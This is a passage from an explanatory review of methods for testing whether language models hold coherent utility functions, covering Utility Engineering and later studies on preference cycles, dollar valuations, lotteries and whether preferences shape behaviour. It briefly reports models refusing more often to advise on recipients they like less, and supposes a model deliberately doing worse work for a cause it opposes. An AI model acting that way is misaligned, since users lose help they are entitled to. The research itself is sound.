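A utility function fitted to random choices can match those choices by chance, but it can't predict new ones better than guessing would. Accuracy on held-out pairs therefore has very high power against random choice. It also has very high power against fixed but arbitrary answers, because the answer to one pair doesn't help predict the answer to another.

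The test has no power against the length rule. In a ranking of 500 outcomes, only about 2% of random pairs are within five places of each other. If the fit did no better than chance on these pairs and got every other pair right, its accuracy would still be 99%.

If a model always answers "A", each outcome in a pair gets half of its choices once the researchers pool the two orders. Its accuracy then depends on how they pick a winner from a 50–50 split, which the paper doesn't specify. If they break ties at random, accuracy is 50%. If they always award ties to the outcome listed first, in both the data and the predictions, it could be 100%.

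The measure has some power against alternating value systems. If a model followed one ordering 60% of the time and its reverse 40% of the time, the majority of 20 answers about a pair would often favor the less frequent ordering, so no ranking could predict more than about 81% of the model's majority choices. A ranking predicts 92% of GPT-4o's, which rules out this split. But if the second ordering determines only 10% of the answers, it almost never changes the majority. If the two orderings are unrelated rather than reversed, they agree on half of all pairs, and the second could determine a fifth of the answers while average confidence stayed at 90%.

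Held-out accuracy depends only on which outcome has the higher fitted mean, so the 500 adjustable standard deviations can't directly inflate it. But a 55–45 split counts the same as a 95–5 split, so accuracy doesn't reflect the differences in choice rates that led Chawla and colleagues to reject a single noisy ranking.

A coherent model could also produce the 8% of choices that the utilities failed to predict. If such a model had a firm preference in 80% of pairs and were indifferent in the rest, its average confidence would be 90%, like GPT-4o's, and even its true utility function would predict only about 90% of its majority choices. If its hesitation were spread more smoothly across pairs, with bell-curve utilities and equal noise, the true utilities would predict about 97%. GPT-4o's score of 92% falls between these two figures.

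If 8% of all choices went against the ranking at random, about 7% of triples would be cyclic, almost three times the reported rate. Reversing the choice between two neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle, so the errors probably fall mostly between outcomes with similar utilities.

### Decisiveness and indifference

Average confidence is the weakest of the three measures. Coin flips score almost 59%, because 20 flips seldom split exactly evenly. Fixed but arbitrary answers score 100%. But a model with complete preferences can score poorly if it values many outcomes equally, since completeness allows indifference.

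Completeness rules out gaps, where the model neither prefers one outcome nor values the two equally. A forced choice hides these gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that many decision theorists don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality. A gap would therefore not be a defect, but no single utility function could represent it.

Mazeika and colleagues discuss a case that could be either indifference or a gap in the model's preferences. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. The researchers conclude that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference. In close cases, GPT-4o tended towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B".

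The paper's main evidence is that averaging the two orders improves held-out accuracy across many models. But averaging would also improve accuracy if the models simply had a position bias, because it removes much of that bias's effect. A constant bonus for the first option would decide close cases but not clear ones, which is the pattern in the car example.

Raising the offer from $3,000 to $3,500 would be more informative. If GPT-4o is truly indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,500 to the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" in both, it is treating the car as equal to two different sums, although it presumably prefers the larger one. No utility function can represent these preferences. The cycle measure could easily miss the inconsistency, because the three pooled comparisons would contain two ties and only one strict preference.

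The example counts against the length rule. "You receive $1,000" and "You receive $10,000" are each one word shorter than "You receive a car", so a model that went by word count would make the same choice between the car and either amount. GPT-4o switched. These few questions therefore test whether a model follows the length rule, which a low cycle rate across hundreds of outcomes cannot do.

### Lotteries and means to an end

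The study also tested whether models value a gamble at its expected utility. The researchers estimated utilities for lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and for the prizes. They measured the average gap between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The gap shrank with scale, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87.

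This test can expose the length rule, which favours the option with the longer description. A lottery takes more words to describe than either of its prizes, so a model following the rule would rank the lottery above both. But the lottery's expected utility must lie between the utilities of the two prizes.

A 50–50 lottery can't show whether a model uses the probabilities, because a model that ignored them and averaged the two prizes would get the right answer. A 90–10 lottery would expose this mistake.

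In other lotteries, the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The gap again shrank with scale (correlation −0.68). But a model can easily pass this test if the possible results have similar utilities. If three candidates have utilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, their weighted average must be between 0.8 and 1 whatever probabilities the model assigns.

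Another experiment tested whether models value some things as means to others. It used 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out and leaves. If promotion has utility r and burnout s, working hard should have utility 0.7r + 0.3s, and not working hard should have utility 0.2r + 0.8s. The utilities of larger models fitted this pattern better.

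The researchers then repeated the analysis with unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, and the fit was much worse. This control shows that the formula doesn't fit just any set of utilities, but it can't show that the models saw hard work as a means to promotion. A model that simply rated both "works hard" and "is promoted" as good would also fit the realistic probabilities better than the reversed ones.

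### Is it more than a curve fit?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that random answers would almost never be approximately transitive over so many outcomes, so a good fit can distinguish random data from data that a utility function produced. They are right about random answers, but random choice and a utility function over outcomes are not the only possible sources of the data.

The breadth of the outcomes excludes some of the other explanations. The proportional rule that could explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's budget choices doesn't apply to a choice between a kayak and an asteroid. But the breadth doesn't exclude a rule that applies to any text. A model might rank all 500 outcomes consistently by scoring how pleasant the words in each description sound, with little regard to what would happen.

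Even a genuine utility function could have almost any content. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes this point under the heading "Coherence alone is not informative", arguing that we can infer little about an AI's likely goals from expected utility theory without further assumptions about its utility function.

Some of the study's more specific results also exclude cases that fit badly. To compare the value of lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N people, and dropped any group or individual whose utilities were too far from such a curve. They found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In a separate analysis of delayed rewards, they left out models with inconsistent answers. The good fits are therefore partly a result of selection.

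The researchers checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they:

- translated the questions into six other languages
- changed the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typos
- rephrased the question
- replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue
- placed the questions after long software engineering logs.

The resulting utilities correlated strongly with one another, while randomly generated utilities did not. This correlation is good evidence against a ranking that depends on a particular label or typo. It is much weaker evidence against the length rule, since a translation of a long description is usually long too.

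Two sets of utilities can also be highly correlated and yet rank many pairs of outcomes in opposite orders. If both sets follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.95, they disagree on about 10% of pairs. At 0.99, they disagree on about 4.5%.

Assigning a role had a much larger effect. When the researchers told a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A model that imitates politicians well should produce this pattern, but as with Gemma-3-27B's personas, the results for the default assistant may not carry over to other roles.

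Larger models score as more coherent than smaller ones, so the procedure doesn't make every model look coherent. But this trend doesn't show what the larger models are consistent about, because a more capable model is probably better at applying any rule consistently, including one about length or tone.

As models got larger, their utilities also became more similar to one another, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. This similarity makes it unlikely that each model has its own arbitrary ranking, but the models could still share a bias. For example, models that all ranked outcomes by the length of their descriptions would agree perfectly.

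The internal evidence comes from statistical probes that predict an outcome's fitted utility from a language model's activity. Mazeika and colleagues compared Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Probe accuracy rose with model size, from near chance in small models to almost that of the directly fitted utilities in large ones.

Because the model processes each outcome on its own, the probe's prediction can't depend on the outcome's position or the alternative. This supports the idea that each outcome has something like a score before any comparison. But a probe would probably also succeed on a model that ranked outcomes by length, because a model's activity usually contains information about a text's length. A successful probe shows that the activity contains enough information to predict the choices, but not that the model uses this information to choose, or that the information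 concerns the outcome's value.

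## Which test designs expose more incoherence?

A test exposes more incoherence when it measures the same preference in several ways that would agree if the model were coherent. Mazeika and colleagues measured cycle rate and held-out accuracy, which couldn't detect a model that ranks outcomes by the length of their descriptions, because each outcome had only one description. Newer designs vary the outcomes, collect dollar amounts as well as choices, or change details that should make no difference.

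### Better and worse versions of an outcome

Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A ladder about a recession, for instance, could run from a severe slump to a barely noticeable one. An audit cut the 146 ladders to 100, keeping only those clear enough for GPT-5.5 to put all seven steps in the intended order.

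Each model then compared every step with the same 30 statements about other topics, and answered each question ten times in each order. For every ladder and statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, from p₁ for the worst step to p₇ for the best. Improving an outcome shouldn't make a model less likely to choose it, so the curve should never fall:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A fall can reveal a preference cycle. A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers step 5 to step 4 when comparing them directly, but also prefers step 4 to some statement and that statement to step 5.

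In direct comparisons between steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better step 97.3% of the time on average, but only 59.5% of their curves never fell. That share ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, which was not trained as an assistant, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

The first two columns of figures below show what these results would look like for other choosers. Apart from the top row, they are calculations, not results from the study.

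| Chooser | Better step chosen in direct comparisons | Curves that never fall |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested, on average | 97.3% | 59.5% |
| Coin flip for every answer | 50% | 0.2% |
| Fixed but arbitrary answer to each pair | 50% | 6% |
| Two opposite orderings, 60/40 | 60% | about 1% at most |
| Always "A" | 50% | 100% |
| Coherent but unsure about three steps | about 95% | 59% |

The test has high power against both kinds of random answer. It also exposes a model that alternates between two opposite orderings, although such a model passes tests based on majority choices if the researcher repeats the questions often enough. The test exposes it because the curves use the win rates themselves, and the model's win rates vary too erratically for seven of them to fall in the right order.

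### Flat curves and unlucky dips

A model that always answers "A" passes the test on every curve. Because each comparison is asked in both orders, every step wins exactly half the time. The curve is therefore flat, which passes because the test allows ties. Only the direct comparisons expose this model.

A coherent model can also produce flat curves. If it values ending malaria far more than its salary, it will choose any step of a malaria ladder over any pay rise. Such a curve is weak evidence that the model treats the seven steps consistently, because it made the same choice at every step.

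Ajayi and colleagues note that the curves for Opus 4.6, the top scorer, were remarkably flat. With reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves had a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of all 16 model configurations. Since 80.1% never fell, at least 22% passed without a significant rise. Across the 16 configurations, the share of curves that never fell and the share that rose significantly correlate at about −0.54. Some of the high scores may therefore come from curves that had little chance of failing.

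Researchers could correct for this by shuffling the win rates within each curve, much as Cherchye and colleagues shuffled consumers' choices among budgets. If a model always rejects the three worst steps and chooses the four best, only one in 35 arrangements of its win rates would pass, while a flat curve would pass in every arrangement. Researchers could then subtract the shuffled pass rate from the real one, so that flat curves would get no credit.

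Conversely, coherent models can fail by chance. Each curve summarises 140 answers, and one different answer can create a dip. For example, with 20 answers per step, a coherent model with true win rates of 0%, 0%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 100% and 100% would still show at least one dip in its measured curve 41% of the time. This model is in the last row of the table, and its results are close to the real average.

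Luck probably doesn't explain most of the real failures, though. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes repeated answers more alike, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. The paper describes a resampling check that would help separate luck from genuine reversals, but doesn't give the check's results.

The strict standard made a large difference for GLM-4.5 Base, which had the lowest pass rate even though 87% of its curves rose significantly overall. The paper's appendix attributes the low pass rate to a strong trend in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The scoring method may be a better explanation. The researchers scored this model by the probability it gave each answer. If the curves used those probabilities directly, exact ties would be very rare, and a curve that would have been flat for another model would almost always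 contain a tiny dip.

### Reasoning and scale

Six of the models took the test both with and without reasoning, meaning that they either worked through the question first or answered immediately.

| Model | Never fall, no reasoning | Never fall, reasoning | Significant rise, no reasoning | Significant rise, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
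| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale, mainly because of the large gains in the GPT-5.4 family. Gains elsewhere were small, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant rise in all six models, so part of the improvement could come from flatter curves instead of more consistent ones.

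The results don't support the claim that coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%. But if flat curves inflate some scores more than others, this measure's model rankings are unreliable, whether they favor larger or smaller models.

The differences between topics are even less certain because they rest on few ladders. With reasoning, the average pass rate was 89% across four ladders on "life and species" and 39% across three on "personal freedom". The paper links this gap to disagreement in the training data. The figure for religion comes from only one ladder.

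### Asking for dollar amounts

A forced choice shows only which option a model prefers, while a dollar amount also shows by how much. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of someone's preferences and had them answer two types of question on that person's behalf. One type asked for the most the person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. The other presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

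If item x is worth U(x) dollars to the person and costs p, they gain U(x) − p by buying it. When the first offer is x at price p and the second is y at price q, the answer to the second type of question should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose a model gives the value of one flight as $400 and another as $550. The flights cost $300 and $400, so the traveller would gain $100 from the first and $150 from the second. The price of the second flight could therefore rise by $50 before the two were equally good. If the model gives that amount as $20 instead, no pair of dollar values fits all three answers. A forced choice between the flights would not reveal the problem, because the model would pick the second flight either way.

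To test all the answers together, Ford and colleagues did the following:

1. Ask each question 15 times and average the answers.
2. Give every item the dollar value that makes the whole set of averages fit best.
3. Calculate the typical error that remains, as a root mean square.
4. Resample the 15 answers to each question to see how large this error could be through random variation alone.

The test covered nine groups of questions per model, three for each type of item. Five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The first three columns of figures below show the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices. The last two compare the direct answer about each of 48 pairs of offers with the answer implied by the two separate valuations.

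| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Amounts differ significantly | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
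| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The last two columns show how much a choice-only test can miss. GPT-5.5's dollar amounts differed significantly for 40 of the 48 pairs, but its preferred offer clearly reversed for only one.

Qwen had the fewest significant disagreements, but its error on hotels was the largest of all, so it wasn't necessarily the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied more from run to run, which would increase the error while making it harder to show that the error wasn't due to chance. If a researcher counted only failed tests, this variation would make Qwen look more consistent.

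The hotel tests also had fewer adjustable values relative to the number of questions, so fitting those values could hide less of the error. Each hotel test had 23 questions and only three rooms to value, while each flight test had 38 questions and 19 flights. But if the errors were purely random and equal in size, this difference would make the flight figures only about a quarter lower than the hotel figures, and the actual gap is far larger.

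Ford and colleagues also checked whether differences add up. If B is worth $30 more than A, and C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. When models compared A and C directly, their answer differed significantly from the sum in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. In an extra test with four examples, splitting one change into eight or 16 steps gave larger errors than splitting it into two.

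All these tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent (quasi-linear utility). A coherent person on a tight budget can violate this assumption. Suppose someone has only $200 and would pay all of it for either of two hotel rooms if the alternative were sleeping outside. Valued separately, both rooms are worth $200 to them, so the rooms appear equally good. If each room costs $100, though, they might pay $80 extra for the nicer one, which would count as an $80 inconsistency. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes binding budgets, so a failure rules out one fixed set of dollar values but not every utility function.

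### Changes that should make no difference

Another approach is to change an irrelevant detail and see whether the choices change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models replied with a single letter.

All twelve models did very well on the traditional tests. They favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one. When a model favoured one portfolio over a second and the second over a third, it usually favoured the first over the third too. Eleven models did so at least 95.7% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 85.7% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. But the study averaged out position bias before this second check, and a rule as simple as "take the higher return" would get a perfect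 score on both tests.

The models did much worse when both portfolios were identical. The score on this test is 1 if a model is equally likely to pick either letter and 0 if it always picks the same one, and nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. The study treats a low score as a violation of reflexivity, the principle that an option is as good as itself. But a coherent chooser could break every tie by picking "A" and lose nothing, yet it would score 0. The test is good at detecting position bias, but a low score isn't evidence of incoherent values.

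The last test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, with a lower return and higher risk. Under a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, this shouldn't change the odds between the original two. If the odds change by a factor f, the score is

2 / (1 + f),

so a score of 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds tripled or fell to a third. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

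This is stronger evidence than the result for identical portfolios. In a random utility model, adding an option can only reduce how often the old ones are chosen, and by no more than the new option's own share. If an AI model is split 50–50 between two portfolios and picks an added bad one 1% of the time, the odds between the original two can change by a factor of at most about 1.02. This limit holds even with correlated noise, which can explain some violations of strong stochastic transitivity.

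According to the study, the order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable while their strength changed. For example, a model that favours one portfolio by 2 to 1 might favour it by 6 to 1 after the bad option appears. A single utility function could then explain which portfolio the model usually chooses, but not how often it chooses it.

The study also includes a rare case of a language model with a known utility function. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function, and part of the training was aimed at passing these tests. The more cautious copy matched its target closely, with an estimated risk aversion of 0.00456 compared with the intended 0.0045. Yet it scored only 0.80 when the bad portfolio appeared, and five of its 120 chains of preferences formed a cycle. Three of the twelve original models scored at least 0.80 without such training. A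 score around 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a utility function, although a score of 0.122 is stronger evidence.

### Choices between gambles

Expected utility theory adds conditions that a test can check. One is independence, a different principle from the one above. It requires someone who prefers $50 to a gamble to also prefer a 10% chance of $50 to a 10% chance of playing that gamble.

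Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on the axioms of independence, completeness, transitivity and continuity, which together are enough to guarantee an expected utility function. Models that reasoned before answering complied with them more often than those that didn't. Prompts and internal adjustments that simulated emotions lowered compliance slightly.

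Better compliance may partly reflect better arithmetic. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply from a sure payment to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout exceeded the payment. A model that calculates average payouts and picks the higher one satisfies all four conditions, so these tests have no power against it. Some of the tasks also gave the model an explicit goal, and consistent answers on those tasks may show only that it can follow instructions.

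Qwen3 departed from this rule when it wasn't given the odds. It usually preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance and the same prize, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. One such choice doesn't violate expected utility, because the model may give the unknown bet less than a 50% chance of winning. To find a violation, a researcher has to offer bets on both outcomes. Suppose a bag contains red and black balls in an unknown mix. If a model prefers the known bet both when red wins the unknown bet and when black does, its choices imply that each colour has less than a 50% chance, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

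### Using all the information in the answers

Most of the tests above check selected conditions, and a model can pass those while violating others. Andrews proposes starting instead from representation theorems, which give conditions that a set of answers meets exactly when some utility function or set of probabilities could have produced those answers. Afriat's theorem does this for budget choices. Checking all of a theorem's conditions therefore detects every set of answers that no such utility function or set of probabilities could have produced.

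De Finetti's theorem does the same for beliefs. A model that gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance can lose money whatever the weather. If it pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 when it rains and 50 cents for one worth $1 when it doesn't, it spends $1.10 to receive $1. By the theorem, a model's stated probabilities avoid every guaranteed loss of this kind exactly when they fit a probability distribution. The largest guaranteed profit against the model gives a graded score of its incoherence.

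A test can detect incoherence only if its questions allow incoherent answers. When budget lines never cross, for instance, no set of choices can violate GARP, so even an exhaustive check has no power.

Better questions can expose more incoherence, and they are easier to ask of language models than of people. Andrews suggests generating many problems, using richer settings than two goods, and having a second model look for problems likely to produce violations. He would also describe the same problem in several ways and count contradictions between the model's choices, which could expose a model that ranks outcomes by the length of their descriptions. But he would keep the model's role fixed within each batch, so that different personas don't count as one incoherent chooser.

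Adding more goods to a test helps only if the number of questions grows too, because random choices almost always satisfy GARP when there are many goods and few budgets. Adaptive questions are a more reliable improvement. A tester who sees each answer before writing the next question can make every new budget line pass through an earlier choice, which maximizes the range of answers that would contradict that choice.

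A determined search for violations also produces false alarms, because a coherent model that makes occasional mistakes will eventually contradict itself. The tester should therefore repeat the questions behind each violation and count it only if it reappears in the new answers.

### When a stricter test rejects a coherent agent

Researchers can also raise a test's power by applying a stricter standard to the same answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, the lenient standard requires answers to agree with one ranking at least half the time. GPT-5.2 met it in ten of 12 sets of choices, and DeepSeek V3.2 in nine. Under the 90% standard, GPT-5.2 passed in six sets and DeepSeek in none. A model that chose at random would fail the stricter standard, but so would a model with a stable ranking in which two of the moral violations are almost equally bad.

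A test of expected utility can detect incoherence from two budgets on which GARP has no power. Suppose a model buys some tickets that pay $1 if it rains and others that pay $1 if it doesn't.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Tickets bought | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2 points | 1 point | 40 rain, 20 dry | 100 points |
| Task 2 | 1 point | 1 point | 100 rain, 200 dry | 300 points |

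Every bundle on the task 2 budget line would cost at least 300 points in task 1, where the model had only 100. The two budget lines don't cross, so no choices in these two tasks could violate GARP.

But these choices do violate expected utility for a buyer who dislikes risk. In task 1, the model bought more rain tickets than dry ones even though they cost twice as much. Such a buyer would do this only if they believed rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. In task 2, the prices were equal and the model bought more dry tickets, which such a buyer wouldn't do if they believed rain was more likely. Echenique and Saito derived a general version of this test in 2015. On these two budgets, about 20% of uniformly random choosers would fail it, while none would fail GARP. Andrews found no study applying such a test to a language model.

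Yet a sensible person could make both choices. Suppose they expect dry weather but have a leaking roof that will cost $40 to fix if it rains. With 100 points, they make sure they can pay for the repair. With 300, they can pay for the repair and put most of the remaining points on dry weather. Their preferences are stable, but money is worth more to them when it rains, and the test assumes it is worth the same in any weather.

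Andrews notes that economists have developed weaker versions of the test that allow for such needs, and others that allow for ambiguity aversion, which some people consider desirable in an AI system. Each weaker version passes more coherent agents, but also more incoherent ones. A model that fails the strict test but passes a weaker one may have a leaking roof, or it may have no stable preferences and have passed by chance. To find out which, a researcher needs new questions that the two kinds of model would answer differently, such as whether the model still buys extra rain tickets after someone fixes the roof.

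## Does passing a demanding test show that a model holds a utility function?

A model that passes a consistency test has chosen as if it were maximising a utility function. People who say that a model has a utility function usually also mean that it ranks outcomes in some lasting way and that this ranking guides what it does. A program that looks up its answers in a table passes every consistency test if those answers are consistent, but it has nothing to guide it when a question is missing from the table.

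A researcher can support the stronger claim by fitting a utility function in one setting and checking whether it predicts what the model does in another.

### Many utility functions fit the same choices

Suppose meat and tomatoes each cost 1 point per kilogram, and a model spends 100 points on 50 kg of each. This choice maximises the product of the two quantities, the sum of their square roots, and the smaller of the two. If the price of meat then doubled, a model maximising the product would buy 25 kg of meat, one maximising the sum of square roots about 17 kg, and one maximising the smaller quantity about 33 kg. Testing more budgets narrows the range of possible purchases, but mostly for prices close to those tested.

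A complete ranking of outcomes doesn't determine a model's attitude to risk. Suppose a model would rather save 1,000 people than 100, and 100 rather than one. Its utility could be the number of people saved or the logarithm of that number. Offered a choice between saving 100 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 1,000 and saving one, it would take the coin flip if its utility were the number saved, and the certain 100 if its utility were the logarithm.

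If some comparisons are missing, even the ranking is uncertain. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions formed 20 groups of ten, and the models compared only questions from the same group. Even if a model ranks every group perfectly, more than 10²⁴³ rankings of all 200 questions fit its choices. The fitting procedure still gives every question a score, because a built-in penalty on extreme scores determines whatever the data do not. Wang and colleagues therefore measured consistency only on pairs that the models had compared.

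When outcomes are uncertain, the fitted utilities also depend on what the model believes. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with a disease. If it thinks the chance of disease is 20%, the diagnosis makes sense only if missing the disease is at least four times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the two errors could be equally bad.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by asking models for the probability of disease in a separate prompt. The models then diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how heavily each model penalized a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the models to state these penalties directly.

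| Model | Decisions matching stated costs | Decisions matching fitted costs | Matching refitted costs, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs have an automatic advantage over the stated ones because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they used to fit them. The score also has no power against a model that always defers, since a deferral cost of zero would match its decisions perfectly. Some of the models did defer almost every time under the basic prompt.

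A better test is whether the costs fitted under one prompt predict decisions under another. If a model's costs were stable, giving it the true probability of disease should change only its beliefs, and the researchers could calculate how much its decisions would improve. The calculated and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, but the calculation was then no longer a prediction. With a probability in the prompt, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. A different utility function fitted the decisions fairly well under each prompt.

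### Do preferences carry over to other choices?

Most preference studies use hypothetical outcomes. Wang and colleagues made each model start work on the option it had chosen. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of a task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks had equally long outputs, models usually picked the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. A model that chose at random, by position or always by length would show no difference between the two kinds of task.

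The gap was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability index was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering. Among the nine that never did, it was 0.58, which is inconclusive.

In the experiment with 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. A language model wrote the other 20, working backwards from essays that models had produced when told to write about anything they liked. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every other category, so what the models wrote freely predicted what they chose to answer. But people had written all the other questions, and the models may have been responding to the wording of the leisure questions instead of their topics.

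Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles (correlation −0.67 for the questions). When they left out models with strong position biases, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for a similar experiment with professional tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Some of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore come from a decline in position bias.

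In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of behaviour. They had five models compare pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for the same preferences in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Models that followed their preferences | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | 5 of 5 | rank correlation 0.94 to 0.98 |
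| Dividing $100,000 among 36 recipients | 5 of 5 | rank correlation 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often to advise on less-preferred recipients | 5 of 5 | rank correlation 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to earn a donation | 2 of 5, and 1 did the opposite | less than 1 percentage point |
| Longer tasks with tools, to earn a donation | 0 of 5 | no significant effect |

The first three results show that the rankings didn't depend on a single prompt. But they have little power to detect a ranking based on an irrelevant feature. A model that favoured whichever organisation had the more familiar name would do so both when stating its preference and when giving advice. Slama and colleagues ruled out one such feature by checking that the preference rankings were unrelated to alphabetical order.

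Preferences carry over less well to settings where the model has something to gain or lose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to care more about a partner's payoff and about the environment in one-off preference questions than in strategic games. It concluded that preferences from the questions do not carry over directly to the games.

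### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

The last two rows of the table concern effort. In the reading test, each correct answer would supposedly help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred. In one of them, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The longer tasks included research questions and hacking challenges, but Slama and colleagues warn that they ran too few of them to detect small effects.

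*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* runs a more powerful test of the same idea. The researchers fitted utilities for seven models, then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For the same piece of work, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and another offered one from the bottom third.

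Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders and decided by majority vote. The researchers used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt, and left ties out of the results.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text wins |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
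| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the win rate with high-utility outcomes was 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect was less than a seventh as large as the effect of asking for more effort. Asking for more effort produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the high-utility outcomes produced none. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference, and neither did a larger gap in utility between the two outcomes.

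One weakness is that most of the low-utility outcomes were still good. Three of the four sets of outcomes involved saving lives, so a low-ranked outcome might be saving one person or one cockroach. A model might try equally hard for any good cause. The fourth set was political policies, some of which the models seemed to oppose. At least five of the seven models ranked a nationwide abortion ban among their three least preferred policies. A model acting on that ranking should have tried to lose, but a larger gap in utility didn't significantly raise the win rate for policies either.

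The models did write worse when winning would fund a harmful cause, so they weren't ignoring the promised outcomes altogether. But the researchers picked these causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a general ranking of outcomes.

### When a mismatch is not incoherence

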